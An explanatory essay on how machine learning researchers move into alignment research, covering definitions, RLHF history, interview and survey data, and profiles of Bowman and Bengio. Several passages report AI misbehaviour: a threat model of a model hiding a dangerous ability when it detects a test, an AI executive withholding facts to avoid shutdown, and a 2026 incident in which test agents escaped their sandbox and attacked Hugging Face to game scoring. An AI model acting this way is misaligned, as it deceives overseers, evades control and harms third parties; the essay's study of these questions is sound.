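# How machine learning researchers move into alignment research

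## What counts as a move into alignment research

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Alignment research is technical work within ML on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. Many alignment researchers first worked on improving AI systems in industry or published in academic subfields such as reinforcement learning.

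It is hard to say who has moved into alignment research, because researchers disagree about where alignment ends and the rest of ML begins, and because a person can change subject, job or purpose without changing the other two.

### The basic terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. That definition leaves open whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that intentions and values can differ, as when a system works faster than anyone can direct it and has to make sound decisions without waiting for instructions. *Defining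 alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) gives a concrete example of an alignment project, in which language models critique other models' output. These models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had marked as flawless.

AI safety research is broader than alignment research. Casper and Mindermann describe the aim of safety research as making AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", and their agenda includes plenty of work that is not alignment, such as filtering weapons-related text out of a model's training data. Better obedience would not prevent this kind of misuse, because a model that obeyed its user perfectly would still help a user who wanted to build a weapon. Authors differ on what alignment includes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists robustness (behaving safely in unusual or hostile conditions) among alignment's four aims, and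 it counts both training aligned systems and gathering evidence about whether the training worked. One author can therefore classify a paper as alignment research that another would classify as general safety research.

Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems more capable, faster or cheaper. A current example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Bengio and colleagues describe. A model attempts a mathematical proof or writes code, an objective test determines whether the attempt is correct, and training reinforces the correct attempts.

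Academic ML means machine learning research in universities, where careers depend mainly on conference papers, citations and grants. In a classic academic project, researchers look for tiny changes to a photograph that make an image classifier give the wrong label. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general models. Few other organisations could pay for a project like building Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Casper and Mindermann single out for its jump in cyber ability.

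A threat model specifies which AI system could cause serious harm, by what mechanism, and under what conditions. In one example, a model recognises that it is in a safety test and hides a dangerous ability, its developer releases it because of the result, and the ability then appears in use. The matching project, which Casper and Mindermann list as a priority, is to build tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

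### From proofs to trained models

In the early 2010s alignment was mostly mathematics, and people who trained neural networks for a living had little to contribute. No general AI system existed to experiment on, so researchers reasoned about hypothetical ones. The best-known group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, worked on what it called agent foundations, the theory of how any goal-directed system reasons and chooses. One of its papers, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out mathematically the idea that agents with very different goals would still seek many of the same means, such as resources.

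Paul Christiano helped change that. He joined OpenAI in 2017 after a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that before he joined, most ML researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on human judgments, because each judgment takes a person's time. He and his colleagues worked on a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

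The first project went surprisingly well, but a language-model version in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. The work stalled until Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018. That team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019 and had to build much of its own infrastructure. By then, an alignment project looked a lot like any other ML project, with training runs, data collection and failed prototypes.

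The jobs changed accordingly. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says in an older review of safety careers that empirical work takes lots of programming and ML engineering, and that theoretical roles are scarcer, particularly for people who would carry out someone else's research plan. Universities have also taken up the subject, and the number of safety papers has grown. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces the call for a special track on alignment at the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a large academic AI conference. Reward modelling is near the top of the track's topic list.

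Ordinary ML training did not teach people the alignment field's ideas, though. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) describes two communities with different basic concepts. ML researchers expected a system's goals to come from a reward function, so even the idea of instructing an AI in plain language fitted badly. Ngo's example of a failed attempt to connect the two communities is weak-to-strong generalization, an OpenAI project that trained a stronger model on a weaker model's imperfect labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more able than themselves. Ngo thought it unpromising from the start because it kept to the older ML concepts. Leo Gao, commenting under the same post, remembered the project as a deliberate attempt to put alignment in terms that ML researchers could work on, and agreed that this had not succeeded. These are two people's judgments of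 one project, made in hindsight. If they are right, the turn to experiments did more to reduce the new skills ML researchers needed than to help them adopt the field's way of thinking.

### Where people do the work

The older 80,000 Hours review lists AI labs, universities and independent nonprofits as employers. Casper and Mindermann's 2026 contributor list gives a fair picture of the options now. It includes people from frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind), nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Palisade Research, and universities such as Berkeley, Oxford, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. It also includes staff of government institutes, which the older review does not mention as employers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and Korea.

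MATS Research, also on the list, runs a paid, months-long training fellowship in which newcomers do alignment research under an experienced mentor. The fellowship lets them try the work, but they still need to find a position afterwards.

### Topic, employer and aim

When people say a researcher "went into alignment", they may mean that the researcher changed topics, employers, or goals. These changes are easy to confuse because all three often happen at once.

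Christiano later changed employers without changing fields. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team until he left at the start of 2021, and when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, still working on how to align future systems. He had gone back from experiments to theory, but that does not count as a move into alignment because he already worked in the field. Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind was also a change of employer.

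Researchers can change topic without changing employer. Ilya Sutskever turned to alignment research while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Ngo, who also worked there, believes that one of the main causes was a talk at OpenAI by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, after which Sutskever began to take seriously situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. This is Ngo's impression, not Sutskever's own account. Sutskever's aim probably changed along with his topic, but a new topic doesn't always mean a new aim. John Schulman, also at OpenAI, moved from reinforcement learning to language models. Christiano attributes the move to technical promise, since GPT-3 had done so well compared with other kinds of model. A researcher could likewise join an interpretability team, which studies what happens inside trained models, because the networks are fascinating and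 the team has the best access to them.

A researcher's aim can also change while their employer and general topic stay the same. 80,000 Hours points out that much academic work relevant to severe risks, such as work on adversarial examples or on backdoors hidden in models, isn't labeled as safety research. Someone who has studied backdoors for years may come to care about them because a future system could conceal a harmful goal in the same way. Perhaps only their choice of the next experiment shows the change.

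"Switch" is most useful as a term for a lasting change of a researcher's main topic to alignment, with or without a new employer. An internal transfer is a switch made by changing teams within one company. The definition relies on topic because papers and job descriptions record it, whereas researchers' aims mostly have to be taken on trust. As a result, it misses a researcher who keeps studying backdoors but starts doing so for the sake of alignment, and it includes someone who moves into alignment because they find neural networks fascinating.

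### Where alignment ends and capabilities begin

Defining alignment research by topic only works if people can tell which topics count as alignment, and RLHF is the standard hard case. It makes models more obedient, but it also makes them better at completing tasks coherently, which is what customers pay for.

Christiano defends his years of work on RLHF by arguing that harder alignment problems are difficult to study until somebody has built the basic solution and seen how it fails, and that several more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. A commenter under the post thought the harm was far greater, arguing that ChatGPT alone led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities and owed most of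 its success to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was a chat assistant anyone could use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He also thought that Schulman's team would have built RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

Both figures are guesses, and no experiment could settle them. The commenter did make one strong point, that people who worked on RLHF had also told him it would probably not have happened without them. If others were about to develop it anyway, those people did less harm but also deserve less credit. That leaves Christiano with the claim that safety researchers gained from having the method early, which seems plausible for work that builds directly on RLHF and much less so for the rest of the field.

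Ngo's August 2024 post starts from cases like this one and argues against classifying research by its effects at all. Good research tends to prove useful in areas nobody predicted. Even when the effects are clear, alignment researchers disagree about which are good because they have different threat models, and the harder they think the problem is, the more existing work they see as useless or harmful. Ngo adds that most ML research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to generalise far. He calls this applications research and warns that it makes the commonly cited ratios of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers very misleading.

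Ngo proposes classifying research on a grid, using two features of the research itself rather than its effects. The first is how much it focuses on a model's worst behaviour rather than its average performance. The worst behaviour may be rare and may appear only when the model predicts it will go unnoticed. The second is how much the research aims to understand the model, especially its internal cognition, rather than to get something to work or describe outward behaviour.

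| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models on more data. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that humans cannot judge unaided, and AI control means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Mechanistic interpretability analyzes a network's internal computations piece by piece. In Ngo's scheme, capabilities research is whatever lies near the top left corner and alignment research is whatever lies near the bottom right, with a spectrum in between. Ngo concedes that the placement of each subfield is subjective.

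Scalable oversight sits at the centre of the grid and MIRI's old mathematical work in the far corner, so by this measure an engineer who leaves a scaling team for an oversight team has moved only halfway. One commenter objected on roughly these grounds. He thought it very important that capabilities researchers move to alignment, but not particularly important that anyone move from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and he thought the latter move might even do harm. Ngo agreed that a position on the spectrum should also reflect how feasible the research is.

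The same commenter preferred a simpler rule, that alignment research is research whose main goal is to make AIs aligned. Ngo replied that many interpretability researchers mainly want to know how neural networks work, and that some people on Anthropic's scaling team may train frontier models to have something to study for alignment. The rule would exclude the first group and include the second. He worried more that funders using such a rule would give grants to people who profess the right motives. The commenter answered that motives are easier to judge than long-run impact because people usually just state them, and that he was offering advice, not a test for grants. That is a good answer for a researcher deciding what to do next, but someone reading a stranger's application has more reason to side with Ngo.

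A later review of the post agreed with its direction but proposed different axes. The reviewer noted that research can look inside a model and still be shallow if it reports only that turning up some internal setting improves the score. The reviewer thought it better to ask whether the work explains a mechanism, and whether the resulting method suits cases where even one failure is unacceptable. The reviewer also wanted to give credit for work on the human side, since people are confused about what they want. Ngo has since grown more doubtful of the label, and in February 2026 he listed "alignment research" among the concepts he finds too vague or confused to think clearly with.

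Christiano offers a test that doesn't require drawing a border around alignment research. He writes that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work, and that a project needs an argument that it helps with some important failure. Getting a model to answer correctly where its overseers cannot easily judge the answer would pass, and so would work on a model that seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. A project that only raises users' ratings of a chatbot would need a further argument, whatever its team is called.

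## Why some researchers switch and most do not

Most ML researchers never consider doing alignment research. The fullest record of their reasons comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. About three quarters of them had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates wrote in the comments on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post that released some of the interviews, that most interviewees had not thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead.

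### What 97 researchers said in 2022

According to the *Interviews* website, Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML 2021, two of the largest ML conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The sample was young and academic, with 38 PhD students and only 15 professors of any rank.

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI able to do all current human jobs, and then presented two arguments. The first, the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive. Its owners want it to make a profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and they have to express those wishes mathematically.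 The second argument, about instrumental incentives, applied MIRI's old point that systems with different goals would seek some of the same means, in this case staying switched on. The AI executive might leave awkward facts out of a memo so that its plans are approved and it isn't shut down.

Interviewees split fairly evenly on the alignment argument. Fifty-five accepted it at some point in the conversation, 40 never did, and two gave no usable answer. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 took both positions within an hour. A slightly larger share accepted the argument about instrumental incentives (55 did and 36 did not).

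Some objectors expected engineers to solve alignment problems during normal development, or to catch them in testing before release. Others thought perfect alignment was unnecessary, or pointed out that humans are not well aligned with each other. Seventeen of the 97 were more worried about people misusing AI.

Gates also asked whether interviewees would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, and three said they already did such work. The 24% is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments or who thought AGI would never come, to avoid frustrating them. If the 42 interviewees who did not answer had all said no, the share would have been 13%.

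It is also hard to generalise from the 97 researchers to the field. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied to the emails, and suspected that those who did were unusually sociable, had time to spare or wanted the payment. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it probably did not attract mainly people who already cared about the subject. The coding of the answers is another weak point, because one person did most of it and nobody checked it systematically.

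Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. Those figures are high for a single conversation, but Gates, who had made the case in the interviews, also asked the follow-up questions. The questions were yes-or-no, and a "new action" could be far smaller than a change of research topic.

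All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Gates had to use GPT-3, which few people outside the field had tried, as the example of what AI could already do.

### What held them back

Almost all of the 13 interested researchers said they would need to learn more about the problem, have a more specific research question, or have better incentives. Gates came to think that people asked "would you work on alignment?" were answering the narrower question of whether their position left room for a project close to what they already did. Interest had little relation to agreement with the arguments. This suggests that a well-chosen problem in someone's own subfield may help recruit them more than another hour of discussion about the dangers of AI.

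The people who accepted the arguments had higher h-indices (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers) on average than those who did not, and they tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates did not correct these results for the large number of comparisons, so they may not hold up, but they count against the idea that only people on the margins of ML, with little to lose, take alignment seriously.

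Researchers who were not interested gave other reasons. Some felt that the problem was not theirs to solve, given their priorities, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of it in current systems first. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of the research to be a good fit. Gates also often found that researchers assumed companies, governments or society in general were already dealing with it.

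Events since 2022 have weakened the demand for examples more than the other objections. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press account, summarises their findings. It reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it.

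This is close to the case Gates described in the abstract. The developers wanted to measure hacking skill, and the agents pursued a high score. The incident also weakens the objection that testing would catch such problems before they did harm, since here the harm resulted from a test. A sceptic can still answer that one security failure is little evidence about whether people could permanently lose control, but can no longer say that present systems offer nothing to study.

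Doubts about AGI have weakened too. Gates found that researchers rarely worried about AGI unless they believed it would come. The most common reason interviewees gave for ruling it out was that they could not see it emerging from current progress. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest results, respondents in 2022 gave this an even chance of happening by 2059. By the end of 2024, that date had moved to 2042. Answers depend heavily on wording, and when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2098.

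Researchers who lack a specific question can now look for one in the Singapore Consensus's list of priorities and in AAAI's dedicated alignment track. The track has also improved incentives by giving researchers an obvious place to submit alignment papers.

The worry about being far from the forefront may have grown, at least for academics. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A professor without access to the most capable models can reasonably think that others are better placed to study them. The feeling that alignment is somebody else's problem could have either weakened or grown. More people work in the field than in 2022, which makes it more visible but also makes it easier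 to leave the work to them.

### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to provide much of what the interested researchers had said they lacked. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced ML professionals. Staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, explained how research directions connected to the person's expertise, and discussed particular jobs, grants and training. They could also refer the person to a list of 41 expert advisers. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of the professionals had only one.

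The people who had calls with Arkose were not typical ML researchers. Arkose wrote to between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. At least 179 of the calls came from emails to authors at the large ML conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and Arkose had selected the authors it considered most likely to benefit.

Arkose reports that 78% of the callers who gave feedback said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but only 52% of callers gave feedback. About 41% of all callers (0.52 × 0.78), or some 126 people, are therefore known to have said so. Because 48% of callers gave no feedback, the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 89%. People who found the call useless probably had less reason to fill in the form, so the lower part of that range seems more likely.

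Acceleration is also a much weaker outcome than a switch. After the call, someone who already planned to apply for a training fellowship in the autumn might apply in the summer instead, which is acceleration without a change of direction. Others might have moved into a part of AI safety outside alignment. Callers also answered straight after the call, when they could only predict what they would do.

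Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, written after staff had held 161 calls, breaks down the predictions of the 86 people who had responded by then. Of these, 61.6% expected to gain at most three months, 13.9% expected to gain three to twelve months, and 3.5% reported a significant change of trajectory. The last group was three people, or just under 2% of the 161 calls, and its share is the closest thing to a rate of switching among Arkose's published percentages. When a reader later asked about career changes, Arkose replied that privacy made it hard to share individual successes, and offered a chart of what callers had reported after six months.

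Arkose closed because it ran out of funding. Over the previous year, it had applied to every major funder of work that brings people into AI safety, and to several minor ones, and had received little or no feedback. Its staff guessed that funders may have feared that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. Since the funders gave so few reasons, the closure is poor evidence that the calls failed. However, Arkose's main evidence for the calls was its clients' own forecasts, and it could not persuade anyone to keep funding it.

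### How worried the wider field is

Gates and Arkose both depended on people willing to talk for most of an hour. Surveys reach more people and require less of each person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. This was the third round of the AI Impacts series. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents after screening. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), analyses 4,260 answers from people who had written AI preprints, a broader group that includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

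The NLP Community Metasurvey provides a comparison. Julian Michael and colleagues ran it in 2022 among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of ML that deals with text and speech.

| Survey | When people answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
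| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Existential risk 3%, alignment and control 4% |
| AI Impacts, fourth round (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Same as in October 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

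It is tempting to read a steady rise in concern down the table, but the 2022 figure doesn't belong on the same scale. A catastrophe can be as bad as a nuclear war without ending humanity or its control over its future, and people differ on how likely something must be before they call it plausible. The nearest later figure is that 51% of respondents in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Respondents in 2022 also came from one subfield. The AI Impacts rounds are better for judging change because they repeat a question, and even there the doubled median exaggerates. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift can carry the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points. (The 2023 mean comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which repeats the question with a different audience.)

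Support for safety research rose earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 49% of respondents wanted it to have more priority in 2016 and more than 70% did in 2023. In December 2024 the figure was 72%. But supporting more safety research required nothing of these respondents. The people Gates asked about doing the work themselves were far less enthusiastic, even though Gates had partly screened them for agreement.

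The surveys seem to differ most on how much existential risk matters to researchers. O’Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the survey's framing. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

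The answers are compatible, though, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation. The question about one worry is probably more useful for predicting switches, because a researcher has only one main topic. In that survey 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse, well ahead of alignment and control. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a similar pattern among 103 researchers whom the news site Cybernews surveyed in October 2026. Most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. A researcher with those priorities might well move into AI safety research but never into alignment.

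Low response rates limit all of this evidence. In its fourth round, AI Impacts heard back from about 10% of the addresses it wrote to. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts every survey anyone started, and the answers they analysed amount to about 4% of their invitations. The 2026 study of a public event on existential risk at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. The audience answered a version of the extinction question before the event, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The wording and the date also differed, but people who choose to attend such an event are plainly a poor guide to the views of people who don't.

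The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few frontier lab staff, because it draws from venues where their employers publish less and less. In the 25 interviews about automating AI research, 20 people ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers.

### Interest, boredom, money and prestige

None of this shows that concern leads researchers to switch. Gates asked interviewees what motivated them in their current work, but dropped the question after 22 had answered, and the large surveys were about beliefs. There is little evidence about the other motives, so we mostly have to reason about what each could explain.

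Interest in the research can explain more than any other factor why some researchers switch and most do not. It fits with the interviewees wanting a problem close to their own work, and researchers can find alignment interesting whatever they believe about catastrophe. But most researchers also chose their current topic because they liked it, which gives them a reason not to leave it for a problem they find important but dull.

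Boredom with a mature subfield can be a reason to leave it, but it doesn't explain why someone would choose alignment. A researcher tired of improving an image benchmark score by half a percent could as easily move to robotics, protein design or larger language models. Boredom probably makes the switch to alignment easier for people already inclined to make it.

Similarly, pay explains why researchers move from academia to industry better than it explains why they choose alignment once there. A frontier lab can offer a postdoctoral researcher far more than a university can, but it offers as much for capabilities research. Researchers who move from a lab to a nonprofit usually take a pay cut.

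The prestige of alignment research may have changed more than any other factor since 2022. At that time, an academic could reasonably worry that colleagues would find the subject eccentric. That worry is less plausible now that Yoshua Bengio, Sam Bowman and Scott Aaronson, all established academics, have publicly described their own moves into the field. For a student who needs papers and a job, a respectable topic may matter more than a persuasive argument about risk.

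Concern about AI can also lead people away from alignment research. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. In video interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research in 2026, Jeffrey Ladish said he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has similar fears and put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, but he stayed because he believes his safety research there directly reduces the risk.

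### What a stated motive can prove

Nanda says he would leave if he stopped believing that his work helped. He may well mean it, but nobody can observe what he would do. Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, told the same interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. The people at Palisade found interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety staff are overrepresented.

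Written accounts of switching have a different gap, because researchers who consider alignment but stay in their field rarely write about the decision. Most accounts come from people who moved, such as Alex Irpan, who joined a safety team at Google DeepMind.

The missing accounts matter because a reason can explain why some people switch only if it is less common among those who stay. By that standard, concern about catastrophe is a rather weak explanation. About half of the respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and most of them work on something other than alignment. Concern may be close to necessary for many switchers, but it cannot be what separates them from the many worried colleagues who stayed. A suitable problem, a job opening or a friend already in the field would be better candidates, though people tend to leave these out when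 they explain a decision in terms of its importance.

Stated obstacles are easier to check than stated motives. If a researcher says they lack only a specific question, someone can give them one and see whether they start. Gates's follow-up comes closest to such a check, although it tested a conversation rather than the offer of a project. None of the 13 interviewees who had expressed interest in alignment reported a new action at work, while some of those who had said they were not interested did. This could easily be luck, given the small numbers. If each of the 13 had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of them acted (0.85¹³ ≈ 0.12). Still, funders and advisers have no good reason yet to treat "I'd be interested" as a prediction that someone will act.

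## Academics who described their switch

Sam Bowman, Yoshua Bengio and Scott Aaronson were established academics before they took up AI safety, and all three have publicly explained the decision. Their accounts show the order in which each of them became worried, had an opportunity to switch and found a workable problem, which the surveys leave out. Three accounts are too few to show how common any motive is.

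### Samuel Bowman

Bowman began as a linguist. He told Chris Potts, one of his doctoral advisers at Stanford, in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2023) that a guest lecture on neural networks had drawn him from the study of speech sounds into natural language processing. To test how much such networks understood, he and his colleagues built a dataset of about 500,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a network had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. He finished his PhD in 2016 and joined New York University, where he helped create GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks that many researchers used as their default test for a few years.

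One of the nine tasks consisted of puzzles that require knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. Some early papers, including the one that introduced Google's BERT model, treated the task as impossible and left it out of their results. Better-trained versions of much the same systems then began to solve it. When Bowman announced his alignment group on an NYU website, he wrote that systems had already matched people on most of the benchmarks that the field had found credible in 2018 or 2019, and that the pace had shocked him. It also bothered him that so much of the progress was accidental. Nobody had designed GPT-3 to work through problems step by step, but it turned out to be a good basis for that.

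He had come across the safety arguments through his charitable giving. The nonprofit Giving What We Can had inspired him to donate to charities unrelated to AI, and this brought him into contact with effective altruists, who discuss the long-term course of technology more than most people do. By the time he announced the group, he was also on sabbatical at Anthropic. Many other NLP researchers saw the same rise in benchmark scores but had no contact with effective altruists or Anthropic.

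Bowman was particularly worried about situational awareness. A model trained with human feedback to be truthful might, if it knows who its developers are and how they think, instead learn to say whatever they believe, true or not. Models at the time did not seem to have this awareness, which was reassuring but left researchers without a real case to study. Bowman chose alignment over policy work because alignment had many open problems that looked like NLP research.

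Potts was not sure the new label meant much. Bowman had explained that one stage of training teaches a model about the world, and that alignment is the separate job of communicating what you want from it. Potts objected that anyone who builds AI systems does this every day. Bowman replied that the term is most useful for thinking about future systems, which might know how to do what people want and still not do it. That is a good reason for the label, but Potts had a point about the work itself, since Bowman could take up alignment without learning a new trade.

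### Sandwiching

One of the new group's projects was a way to test methods of scalable oversight. Ajeya Cotra had proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman was first author of the paper that tried it out, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The design is called "sandwiching" because researchers look for a task on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts.

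Medical advice would be a suitable task. A model may have learned a lot of medicine without reliably giving the best answer it could. Members of the public try to get sound advice from it. They can question it, make it argue against itself or retrain it, revising their approach as often as they like, but they can't ask a doctor. Doctors then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model they have carefully supervised themselves. If the two perform equally well, the public's method of oversight has made up for their ignorance of medicine. Otherwise, the gap measures how far the method falls short.

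Bowman and his colleagues ran a simplified version with two existing sets of hard questions. Participants could not retrain the model, and they used a very basic method of oversight, drawing out the model's knowledge in conversation. The method worked imperfectly but surprisingly well. According to the summary in *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), people using the model did better than they did unaided, and also better than the model did alone. The second comparison is more important because people could have improved on their unaided scores just by copying a better-informed model. To beat the model as well, they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

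This is still a long way from supervising a deceptive model. The model in the experiment was unreliable but not deceptive, and a deceptive one could select the errors its users were least likely to notice. The design also needs experts who know the right answer, so researchers have to extrapolate from tasks that some people can judge to tasks that nobody can.

Later researchers have moved the design closer to everyday use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in plain language and leave the programming to a model. The non-expert is the user, who can't fully specify the program or check it. The model writes a document describing what the program should do, and an expert who didn't help write it judges how well it reflects what the user meant. This tests alignment more directly than quiz questions do.

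A benchmark builder was well placed to run such experiments because most of the work is the same: finding questions with dependable answers, recruiting participants, writing clear instructions for them and excluding careless ones. Bowman had done all of this for his sentence pairs. As his datasets later became smaller and more demanding, he replaced anonymous online workers with freelancers he knew individually, and then with senior PhD students. The Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman* describes his group's focus as benchmarking, data collection, human feedback and empirical analysis rather than model design or theory.

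He also had experience controlling what participants knew. For the sentence pairs, he asked workers to write sentences as if they were captioning a photograph, but didn't show them any photographs, because these would have given them background that the network wouldn't have. Sandwiching requires similar control, because an experiment can't test oversight if the non-experts already know the answers.

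Bowman kept his methods but gave up most of his university work. About a dozen researchers joined his NYU group at the start. According to his web page, he led the group from 2022 to 2024 and now works on technical safety at Anthropic while on long-term leave from NYU, where he is still officially an associate professor. On an older page, he wrote that he was still advising research at NYU but not accepting new students. His announcement of the group explains in detail why he founded it, but he wrote it before he stopped leading the group, so it doesn't explain why he stopped.

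### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's position was more painful because he had helped develop deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which all these systems depend. In an open letter published by Transformer on 8 October 2026, he writes that for a long time he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, meaning he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find solutions in time.

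Gates's interviewees often made the same assumption about other people. An interview could not show whether they had weighed the evidence or, like Bengio, made the assumption because it was convenient. People rarely notice their own motivated reasoning, so they would not mention it when asked what was holding them back. If Bengio's case is at all typical, lists of stated obstacles leave out an important one, motivated reasoning.

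By Yoshua Bengio's account, ChatGPT made him realise that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and that nobody yet knew how to control the systems it was heading towards. He could not bear the thought of leaving his children's and grandchildren's future to chance. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, he signed the open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

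In the 2026 letter, Bengio is recalling an event from almost four years earlier, and he wrote it to persuade. He wants frontier lab employees to examine their reasons for staying, and he urges those who put safety first to leave. A story in which he deceived himself and then stopped helps his case. But scientists rarely volunteer that they ignored good arguments for bad reasons, and the admission doesn't obviously help his reputation, so there is some reason to believe it. A lab researcher could also accuse Bengio of deceiving himself now, since he runs an organisation that is trying to raise billions of dollars and has his own motives for believing its approach will work.

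That organisation is LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. It aims to build AI that is safe by design, won't scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. Bengio calls the main idea Scientist AI, and he had a slot on it in the NeurIPS tutorial on alignment by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025).

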